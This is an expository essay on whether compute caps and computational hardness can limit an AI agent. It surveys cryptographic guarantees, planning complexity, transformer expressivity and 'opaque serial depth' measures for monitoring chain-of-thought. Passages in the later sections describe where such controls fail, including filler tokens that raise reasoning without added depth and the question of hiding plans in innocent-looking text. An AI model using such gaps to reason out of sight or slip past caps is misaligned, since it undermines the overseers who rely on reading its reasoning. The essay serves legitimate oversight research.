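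Call that probability p. Someone who wants to open one particular file can encrypt 999,999 similar files with keys of their own, put the target at a random place among them, and let the agent loose on the whole collection. The agent can't tell which file is the target, so it opens that one with a probability of at least p divided by a million. By assumption this is at most about one in 34 trillion, so p is at most about one in 34 million. (The extra encryption adds a negligible number of operations.)

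The proof is sound, but the assumption could be false. Williams's example is the assumption that nobody can factor a 2,048-bit number with a circuit of a million gates. Much of online commerce depends on something like this being true, but it is unproven. The best published methods for ordinary computers take around 2^112 operations, about 500 million times the agent's budget, but a large quantum computer could factor such a number easily with Shor's algorithm. Such assumptions sometimes fail, as happened with SIKE, an encryption scheme that reached the fourth round of a US government competition for new standards. Its designers intended breaking it to take about as much work as guessing a 128-bit key, but in 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

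These are still the most useful guarantees for an operator, because they cover randomly chosen keys, whereas worst-case bounds cover only the hardest inputs. They can protect passwords, payment systems and the agent's own access controls, but not if the agent persuades an employee to hand over the key.

The guarantees so far, from strongest to weakest, look like this for a cap of 10^25 operations:

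| Kind of guarantee | Examples | What it gives an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional and concrete | Checking a list of 10^26 digits; guessing a key by black-box search; Stockmeyer and Meyer's logic | A stated input size at which every capped program sometimes fails, or a stated limit on its chance of success |
| Unconditional and asymptotic | Time hierarchy theorem; generalised chess and checkers | Proof that large enough inputs are out of reach, but no figure for how large |
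| Conditional and concrete | Ciphers; factoring 2,048-bit numbers | A figure for random keys, valid until someone finds a better attack |
| Conditional and asymptotic | NP-complete problems, if P ≠ NP | No figure, even if the conjecture is true |

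## Do complexity limits prevent good planning?

Planning means finding a series of actions that leads to a goal. The simplest method is to try every possible series, and a compute cap severely limits how far ahead this method can look. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 moves (Marsland, 1986, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*). Counting the moves of both players, there are 35 positions to consider one move ahead, 35 × 35 = 1,225 two moves ahead, and 35^d at d moves ahead. If the agent needs one operation per position, its 10^25 operations are enough to look 16 moves ahead. With a thousand times as many, it could look 18 moves ahead.

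### Pruning the tree

Chess programs skip most of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply. It then tries move B and finds that one reply leaves it a queen behind. B is already worse than A, so the program can ignore the other 34 replies to B. It still chooses as well as a program that examines every position to the same depth.

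Pruning saves the most when the program tries the best move first in every position. To show that a position is worth at least a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of its own turns and all 35 replies at each of its opponent's. Over d moves, that comes to about 35^(d/2) final positions. To show that the position is worth no more than that score, it needs one good reply for the opponent and all of its own moves, which is about the same number again. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that, with W moves in every position, the minimum is

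> W^⌈d/2⌉ + W^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 final positions,

where ⌈d/2⌉ and ⌊d/2⌋ are d/2 rounded up and down. (The 1 comes off because one line of play belongs to both halves of the argument.) In this ideal case the agent can look 31 moves ahead on the same budget, almost twice as far.

If the program always tries the worst move first, pruning saves nothing. Real programs come close to the ideal because they search one move ahead, then two, then three, and begin each round with the moves that looked best in the last one. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. Where a program could cut a search short, the first move it tried was enough to do so roughly 90% of the time or more, except near the ends of lines in Othello, where the figure was 75%. Published chess programs examined 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum.

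A chess program can search even less than that minimum, because the formula assumes that every line of play leads to new positions, but the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position. Plaat and colleagues found that reusing stored results cuts the minimum by a factor of four for chess at nine moves ahead, and by a factor of nine for checkers at fifteen. A program can reduce the search further by refuting bad moves in ways that leave the opponent few replies, such as a series of checks. Nobody knows the true minimum, since calculating it would take too much computation.

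A program can look further still if it considers only the moves that seem most promising:

| Method | Moves ahead with 10^25 operations | Moves ahead with 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | 16 | 18 |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best move always first | 31 | 35 |
| Three most promising moves in each position | 52 | 58 |

Today's strongest chess programs rely heavily on this kind of selection, although in 1986 Marsland thought it unreliable because the program may discard the one move that matters. How well a program plays depends on how well it guesses which moves to consider and how well it scores the positions where it stops. Marsland describes how a program that is about to lose its queen may sacrifice one pawn after another to delay the capture until just beyond the last move it examines. It then scores the position as if the queen were safe and only four pawns were lost.

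### How hard is planning in general?

The standard simple model of planning is STRIPS, named after a system from the Stanford Research Institute. It describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the parcel is in the van". Each action requires some conditions to be true or false, and changes others. The question is whether any series of actions leads from a given starting state to a given goal.

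Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE.

The first half of the proof shows that a program can check whether a plan exists without storing the plan. With n conditions there are 2^n states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2^n steps. The program tries each state as a possible halfway point and checks whether half the steps are enough to get from the start to that state, and half from there to the goal. It does both checks by the same method, and never has to store more than about n states at once. For the second half,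 Bylander translated the workings of a Turing machine into actions. The conditions record the symbol in each cell and the position of the head, and a plan exists exactly when the machine outputs "yes".

Some plans have to be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disc at a time and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. If writing down a move takes one operation, the agent can write out the solution for 83 discs but not for 84. But it doesn't need the full list to choose its next move. On every other turn it moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three, and in between it makes the only other legal move.

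Bylander's theorem doesn't give a number of computing steps to compare with a cap. It concerns the hardest cases, and nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems lie outside P, although nearly all experts believe they do. Restricting the actions can also make planning easy. If each action requires some conditions to be true but none to be false, and changes only one condition, a program can find a plan in polynomial time. Bylander's example is a slightly modified version of the usual problem of rearranging stacks of blocks. A program can put every block on the table, then build the new stacks from the bottom up, moving each block at most twice. Finding the shortest plan for the same blocks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

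Researchers still don't know exactly how hard planning is when each action has one requirement and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used about two weeks of computing time to show that with six conditions, no shortest plan has more than 39 actions, although there are 64 states. Two of them had conjectured in 2024 that plans in this model never become exponentially long.

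### Chance and missing information

An action can have uncertain results, as when a van gets stuck in traffic. A Markov decision process models this by giving the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, along with a reward or penalty. The planner looks for the best policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete if the agent always knows the current state. A program can therefore solve it in polynomial time, but using many processors at once probably wouldn't speed it up much.

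The usual method for planning a limited number of steps ahead works backwards from the last step and stores the best action for each state. Suppose there are a million states, each with ten actions, and each action has ten possible outcomes. The program evaluates 10^8 outcomes per step, so planning a thousand steps ahead takes about 10^11 operations. A tree of the same possibilities has 100 branches at every step, so searching it with 10^25 operations would cover only 12 steps.

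That works because all the states are listed and there are only a million of them. A hundred yes-or-no conditions make about 10^30 states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that the best policy can't be found in polynomial time when the input is a short description of the process instead of a full list of states.

If the agent sees only part of the state, its best action may depend on everything it has seen so far. With ten actions and ten possible observations, there are 100^t possible histories after t steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete in this setting, and NP-complete if the agent observes nothing. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether a good enough policy exists. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits this result to Madani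 and colleagues.

An agent that runs a business or negotiates by email never sees the whole state of the world, so its planning problems resemble partially observable ones.

### The argument that complexity keeps AI weak

Several writers have concluded that limits like these will hold AI back. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that most real problems become much harder as they grow, and that designing intelligence is probably one of them. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. This is about 70% of the AI's own level.

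Walsh (2016) argues more generally in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no amount of computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. Both writers were arguing against a runaway increase in machine intelligence, though Walsh still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

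The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. To Naam's figure of 70%, the simplest answer is that an AI could copy itself, which gives a new AI at 100% of its level for almost no work. Gwern also rebuilt the general argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-complete problems.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
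3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

These premises imply that a very capable AI would change little. One more premise, that many small effects add up to a small total, extends this conclusion to all AIs together. The reasoning is valid, but it needs all five premises, and Gwern considers each one false or doubtful.

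### Typical problems and nearly perfect answers

The first two premises don't distinguish the worst case from the cases that come up in practice. The first section's method for finding the shortest route through 30 stops takes about n²2^n operations for n stops, so it would exhaust the agent's budget at 71 stops. Other programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and proved that no route is shorter. They calculate a lower bound on the length of any route, then raise that bound and shorten their best route until the two lengths are equal, so they don't have to examine the routes one by one.

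Planning problems can often be solved in practice too. A program can translate "is there a plan of at most 20 steps?" into a list of logical conditions, with one variable for each fact and each action at each step, and pass the list to a general solver. Gwern cites a 2012 planner by Jussi Rintanen that did this for a satellite problem from a planning competition. The problem had 989,250 actions and 5,185 state variables, enough for about 10^1,561 states. The planner took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time for translation.

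These successes are empirical, and nobody can prove that the next problem will be as easy. Some problems are hard in nearly every case, as breaking a good cipher seems to be. Still, an operator who expects a capped agent to fail at a large planning problem because planning is PSPACE-complete will probably be wrong.

An agent can also save a lot of work by accepting an answer slightly worse than the best one. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour. Proving this doesn't require finding the shortest tour, only a lower bound on its length.

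Walsh anticipates this reply. He accepts that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that AI manages with rules of thumb, but he claims that some classes of problems can't be solved well "even approximately". One example is finding the shortest tour of n towns, where some pairs are joined by a road of length 1 and every other pair by a detour of length 1,000n. A tour that uses only roads has length n, and any other tour is longer than 1,000n. A program that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would therefore reveal whether a tour by road exists. That question is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can perform this well on every case, and Walsh's claim is true.

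Ordinary maps don't allow such extremes, because a direct journey is never longer than one through a third town. Some programs guarantee good results for distances like that. Other problems have a sharp threshold. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem mentions three different variables, random choices of true and false satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for lists where all the conditions can be met. This result is also about the worst lists. Walsh doesn't show that the problems an AI would need to solve are among those that are hard to approximate.

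### Small advantages

The third premise is right about exhaustive search, where a thousand times the computation lets an agent look two more moves ahead. It fails when one agent has a better method. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. An AI could outdo people with better rules of thumb, even if it couldn't solve every hard problem. Gwern adds that a capable AI could get more computers, but that reply doesn't apply to an agent under an enforced cap.

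The value of a small advantage depends on the competition. A parcel company whose profits are only a few percent of revenue can gain a lot on its rivals by shortening its routes another 1% or 2%, while the same saving hardly matters to a family planning a holiday.

Small advantages also accumulate. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo about 94% of the points in a single game. If no game is drawn, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, an investor who earns 8% a year has about 59% more money after 50 years than one who earns 7%, if both started with the same amount. The fifth premise therefore fails wherever an agent can reinvest what it gains.

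### Where hardness still counts

The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has nothing practical to tell us about the limits of AI. A particular problem may have a regularity that the general problem lacks, or the agent may find a way to avoid solving it. Some commenters objected that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, whose number grows very quickly. Others pointed out that an agent can't calculate how people will react to its plan, and that approximations add uncertainty at every step.

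The objection about prediction is a strong argument against long, fixed plans. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only ten days, and no amount of computation can supply the missing accuracy. But an agent can often act, look at the result and correct itself. A person can balance a broom on one hand by responding to its tilt, without predicting where it will be in a minute. Chaos limits an agent most when it gets only one attempt, whether or not its computation is capped.

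In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Pebblebed, 2025), Keith Adams argues that hardness is a useful concept because its definition applies to every program, however smart, whereas nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence". He wants engineers to use hard problems to confine AI, as cryptographers use them to stop attackers, and he expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain AI even if engineers don't.

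The first of these ideas holds up well. Even the LessWrong post predicts that a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers, though an attacker may find a way around them. The second is much weaker. Adams's examples of hard problems are finding the travelling salesman's best route, satisfying logical conditions like those in 3-SAT, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. All three are NP-complete in their yes-or-no versions, but programs often solve large cases of the first two, and a polynomial-time method gets within any chosen percentage of the best packing. This is why cryptographers rely on random keys and not on NP-completeness.

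The only firm limit on the agent with 10^25 operations is that it can't examine more than about 10^25 possibilities one at a time. This protects an operator when the agent has no better method than trial and error, as when guessing a random key. It gives little protection when a problem has structure, as delivery routes and satellite schedules do, because the agent can rule out most plans without examining each one.

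## What does a limit on sequential steps mean for language models?

A budget of 10^25 operations limits how many possibilities an agent can examine, however it arranges the work. An operator could also cap the work's serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions. A program that adds them one at a time to a running total does every addition in sequence, so its serial depth is 999,999. A program that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, does the same number of additions in 20 rounds, so its serial depth is 20. (Nobody has found a similar rearrangement for the 80 trillion squarings in Rivest's time-lock puzzle.) A cap on total operations allows both programs or neither. A cap of 20 on serial depth rules out the first but allows the second, even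 if a thousand copies of it run in parallel.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that does a lot of work in parallel and little in sequence. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. A chip can work on all the positions in a layer at once. Information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. To build on a finished result, the model has to write it as a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next forward pass.

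The agent's model has 10^11 active parameters and 100 layers. One forward pass takes at least 2 × 10^11 operations, but the longest chain of operations that each depend on the one before is only about 9,300 long (by a formula explained below). If the agent writes 5 × 10^13 tokens and each depends on the last, the chain can grow to about 5 × 10^17 operations.

### Answering at once

Theorists study a single forward pass by comparing it with shallow circuits. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a fixed depth, however long the input is. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs.

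The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out assumptions under which a transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention takes averages over the whole text, which MAJORITY gates can compute in a fixed number of rounds. The transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

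Most experts believe that two problems lie outside TC0. One is working out the final order of five cups from a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The other is deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. But nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P, so these limits rest on an unproven assumption.

They also depend on how precisely the network calculates. The theorem allows the bits per number to grow in proportion to log n for an input of n tokens, which is just enough to store a position in the text. If the number of bits stays fixed, as it does on real chips, transformers can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates. The limit is also AC0, even with unlimited precision, if attention lets each position draw information from only one other position in each step.

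Unconditional proofs show that no circuit family in AC0 can compute MAJORITY or solve the cups problem, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can do either for inputs of every length. But these results don't give a length at which a particular model must fail. A program can combine neighbouring instructions for the cups in pairs, which takes 20 rounds for a million instructions. A model with 100 layers might handle a very long list if it had learned this method in training.

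### Thinking in text

A chain of thought changes the result, and the length of the chain determines by how much. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can do if it writes a given number of tokens before it answers:

| Tokens of reasoning for an input of n tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
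| Proportional to log n | Only problems solvable in logarithmic space |
| Proportional to n | All those a finite automaton can solve, but none that need much more than n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |

Logarithmic space means working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, enough for a few counters. Later results tightened the bound in this row. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey places transformers with logarithmically many reasoning tokens in TC0, the same class as transformers with none. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places transformers with logarithmically many reasoning tokens in AC0 when precision is fixed.

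Such short chains add so little because a circuit could examine every possible chain in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. With a vocabulary of only two symbols, a chain of log n tokens could take only n forms. A real vocabulary of 2^17 tokens gives n^17 forms, which is still a polynomial. But for a million-token input, that is 10^102 possible chains of 20 tokens, so the theorem is little help to an operator judging how much 20 tokens of thought add in practice.

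A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. It can solve the cups problem with only 120 states, one for each order of the cups. If the model can write one token per instruction, it can record the new order after each one, so each forward pass has to work out only one rearrangement.

For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, using one token for each step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. The model has nowhere to store the tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

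Attention makes this awkward because it computes averages, not sums. After i tokens the model has the position x only as x/i, and it must compare this with positions from earlier tokens, which it divided by different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by forming the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scaling it to length 1. The scaling cancels the division by i, so the same position always gives the same list. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 only if the positions are equal.

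This construction needs a slightly unusual transformer. Its attention is spread evenly over the tokens with the highest score and gives no weight to the rest, each token attends to earlier tokens but not to itself, and each layer can rescale a chosen part of the internal state separately. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit and precision grows with log n.

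The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, but Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, including rearrangements like those of the cups and repeated squaring like that in Rivest's puzzle. On the tasks that seem to need sequential work, models without a chain of thought needed very many layers or failed. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once the number of layers passed a low threshold.

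So a limit on the depth of each forward pass doesn't limit how much sequential work a model can do if it is allowed to keep writing. But the limit does mean that such work takes a lot of computation. With this method, the agent's model needs at least 2 × 10^11 operations to simulate one step of a Turing machine.

### Must agents fail above a certain complexity?

*Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that a language model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs on the prompt. It estimates that number at about N² × d for a prompt of N tokens, where d is the number of values that represent each token. Its theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will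 unavoidably hallucinate".

The starting point is sound, since no program can do a task in fewer operations than the task requires. But the figure is far too low for short prompts. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations for any 17-token prompt on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, which matches the usual estimate of two operations per weight for each token. Their formula gives fewer than a million because it keeps only the term that dominates when N is much larger than d.

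The theorem also fails for one of Sikka and Sikka's own examples, matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The matrices together have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 2n² tokens. By their formula, the model then performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is always more than n³.

Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 routes to compare, assuming the checker uses no shortcuts. The first section's method, which builds up from smaller sets of stops, needs about 4 × 10^8 operations, fewer than the small Llama model performs for 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka cite the time hierarchy theorem as proof, but it shows only that some problems need more time, not that these examples do.

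A more basic difficulty is that the bound covers processing the text once, while a reasoning model processes it again for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each step still has the same limited complexity. It does, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that many limited steps can add up to any computation in P. Sikka and Sikka also argue that models have too few tokens for many complex tasks, which is a better argument because it concerns the total computation.

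The Tower of Hanoi shows how far that argument goes. If writing a move takes ten tokens, the agent's 5 × 10^13 tokens are enough to list the solution for 42 discs but not for 43. If the agent instead writes a short program and runs it on an ordinary computer under the same cap, it can reach the previous section's limit of 83 discs. The limit comes from the cap on total operations, whatever the complexity of a single response.

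*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about loops and tools. The agent it describes has a memory, one transformer that decides what to do next, and another that carries it out. Simple tools read from the memory, write to it and check whether to stop. In each round the agent performs one step of a Turing machine, and it needs at most one more round than the machine takes steps. A universal Turing machine can run any program, so an agent of this kind can too, given enough rounds and memory.

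Qiao and colleagues also prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do this for inputs of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. This is because the numbers that mark positions in the text eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Such a transformer must eventually fail at ordinary arithmetic, for example, as the expressions get longer. The result is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which covers transformers whose precision can grow with the length of the text. The difference matters little for a capped agent, because its budget already limits how much text it can read.

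They tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. One version of each model wrote a single response, while the other worked in a loop that chose one operation at a time, calculated it and stored the result. At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points for three fairly small models. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because a mistake in any round makes the final answer wrong. Across all the expressions, the loop raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 73% to 83%, so the model still made many errors even though the loop can compute anything in theory.

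Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together can do more than one model can alone. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers every agent built on a language model.

### Counting the steps between tokens

If a model can do long sequential reasoning only by writing it down, people have a chance to monitor it by reading the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this idea into a measurement. They treat everything the model does as one large circuit and mark the points where people can understand the information passing through, such as the tokens it reads and writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. (Without the limit on size, a huge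 table of answers would make almost any computation look shallow.)

Each gate in the circuit performs one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a function to one number. Adding k numbers takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Every hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

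1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1), adds the results (depth 2) and applies the ReLU (depth 1), for a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1) and adds them up (depth 2), for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 9, although the network performs 47 operations.

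Brown-Cohen and colleagues then did the same for Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest text each model accepts, they got an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but a bound only 2.6 times as high, because widening a layer adds mostly parallel work. Longer texts also add little to the bound. For the smallest model, doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps.

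Other designs can have far longer hidden chains. In the following table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of a layer, and the formulas leave out constant factors:

| Design | Longest chain between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
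| Transformer that feeds its internal state back in instead of writing text | L × (steps of reasoning) × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

For a model with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, and a text of a million tokens, the first formula gives about 3,300 and the second about 13 million. In the third design, the length of the chain is the depth of a forward pass times the number of hidden reasoning steps, so a thousand steps make the chain a thousand times as long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people can't read the internal state in this design, which may not always be true.

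### A second yardstick

In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). Their main aim is a clearer rule for which points count as readable. A point counts only if the model has first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Developers must also not then add symbols that have no human meaning, or train the model to use the tokens as a code for its internal states. Developers can apply this rule before training begins, because it depends only on the design and the training plan.

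Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates that can each compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One such gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, or take in four 16-bit numbers packed in pairs. With these gates, their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. A limit on depth, like a count of operations, has no definite meaning until someone specifies the gates.

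For a standard transformer that can attend to all S tokens of its text, they estimate the depth as

> L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

For the agent's model, with 100 layers of width 10,000 and a million tokens of text, this comes to 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300.

Among models with public weights, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with the growth of training compute and project that depth will grow about 22% a year, which would double it every three to four years. Among public models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth could grow much faster in a looped transformer, which runs through some of its layers several times before it writes a token, because repeating the whole stack ten times makes the model ten times as deep.

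Some designs are hard to classify. Mamba normally passes an internal state from token to token, but it counts as fairly shallow because an equivalent parallel calculation has only moderate depth. By contrast, a repeated calculation on just 16 numbers adds about 12,200 steps to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth, even though it uses no learned weights and could hardly support hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

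### What an upper bound guarantees

Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a network is probably intractable, so both teams calculate upper bounds on its depth. The depth of any circuit that does the same work as the network is an upper bound, because the shallowest such circuit can be no deeper. The calculation needs only the network's design, so the bound holds for every model of that design, whatever its weights, including models that nobody has trained yet.

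But the guarantee covers only the length of the chain. To know that a task is out of reach, an operator also needs a proof that the task requires a longer chain. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems in P have no circuits of very low depth, including planning in a Markov decision process. Those results describe how depth must grow with the size of the problem, but they don't give a figure to compare with 9,300. A chain of several thousand steps, each with room for millions of parallel operations, might be enough for a good deal of planning. The weights may also hold results computed during training, which would shorten the chain needed at run time.

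The bound also doesn't show that the text accurately records the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues' rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish, because they want a measure that developers can apply in advance. Whether a model could hide a plan in innocent-looking text is a separate question.

### How much can models do without writing?

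Tests can show what models achieve within this depth. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a co-author of Sheffield's, gave language models maths problems and made them answer immediately. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got half of the problems right when they would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are a weak point because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of ability more broadly, with over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks.

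Sheffield and colleagues point out that any such test may score a model too low, because a model that must answer at once may not use its full ability. Researchers can train the model on similar questions first, but the test may then measure abilities it gained from that training.

Depth seems to have grown much more slowly than these scores. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If Greenblatt's trend held from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Opus 4.5's in November 2025, the time models could manage without writing grew about twelvefold.

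This comparison is only suggestive. Pachocki's statement covers OpenAI's models, whereas Opus 4.5 comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published its depth. Models also became larger in other ways and trained on more and better data, so they could do more work in parallel and had more knowledge. The figures don't separate the effects of these changes, but they do suggest that capping depth at GPT-4's level would not have kept models at GPT-4's ability to answer without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki's statement is also consistent with a recent jump in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

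Greenblatt also found a way to raise scores without adding sequential steps. He placed meaningless filler, such as numbers counting up from 1, between the problem and the answer. Opus 4.5 still had to answer immediately, but its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 45% to 51%. The filler contains no hints, and the model doesn't choose it, so it can't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. But it gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, and the answer can draw on all of them. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, adding 300 tokens of filler to a 200-token problem would raise the bound on depth by only about ten steps, while more than doubling the number of operations. An operator who caps only the depth of a forward pass therefore doesn't prevent this kind of improvement.

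## Is there a best way to use a fixed number of operations?

Two agents with the same cap can achieve very different things, so an operator may want to know how much better the best possible program would do than the current one. But in 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, no program is optimal or even close to optimal.

### Functions with no fastest program

Blum wanted results that hold for any machine and any reasonable way of counting costs. He required only two things of a measure of cost:

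1. Running a program on an input has a definite cost if the program halts, and no cost at all if it runs forever.
2. Some program can tell, for any program, input and number m, whether the cost is exactly m.

The number of steps a program takes meets both conditions. We can check whether a program takes exactly a million steps by running it for a million steps and seeing whether it stops on the last one. The number a program prints meets the first condition but fails the second, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever print a million.

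Blum's speedup theorem holds for every measure that meets these conditions. For steps, one version reads:

> There is a function with yes-or-no answers such that, whenever a program computes it in T(n) steps on input n, another program computes it in at most log₂ T(n) steps, for all but finitely many n.

There is also a program faster than the second one, and so on without end. The theorem holds for any other computable speedup too, however extreme.

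The construction uses a sequence that grows extremely fast. It starts with h(1) = 2, and each later number is 2 raised to the power of the one before, which gives 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. The construction also numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. To set the function's answer for input n, it goes through the programs numbered below n and finds the first remaining program, i, that finishes on input n within h(n − i) steps. It makes the function's answer the opposite of program i's and permanently crosses i off the list. If no remaining program meets its limit, the answer is "no".

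If program i computes the function correctly, it is never crossed off, because crossing it off would make the function's value differ from the program's output. So program i must take more than h(n − i) steps on every input n beyond some point.

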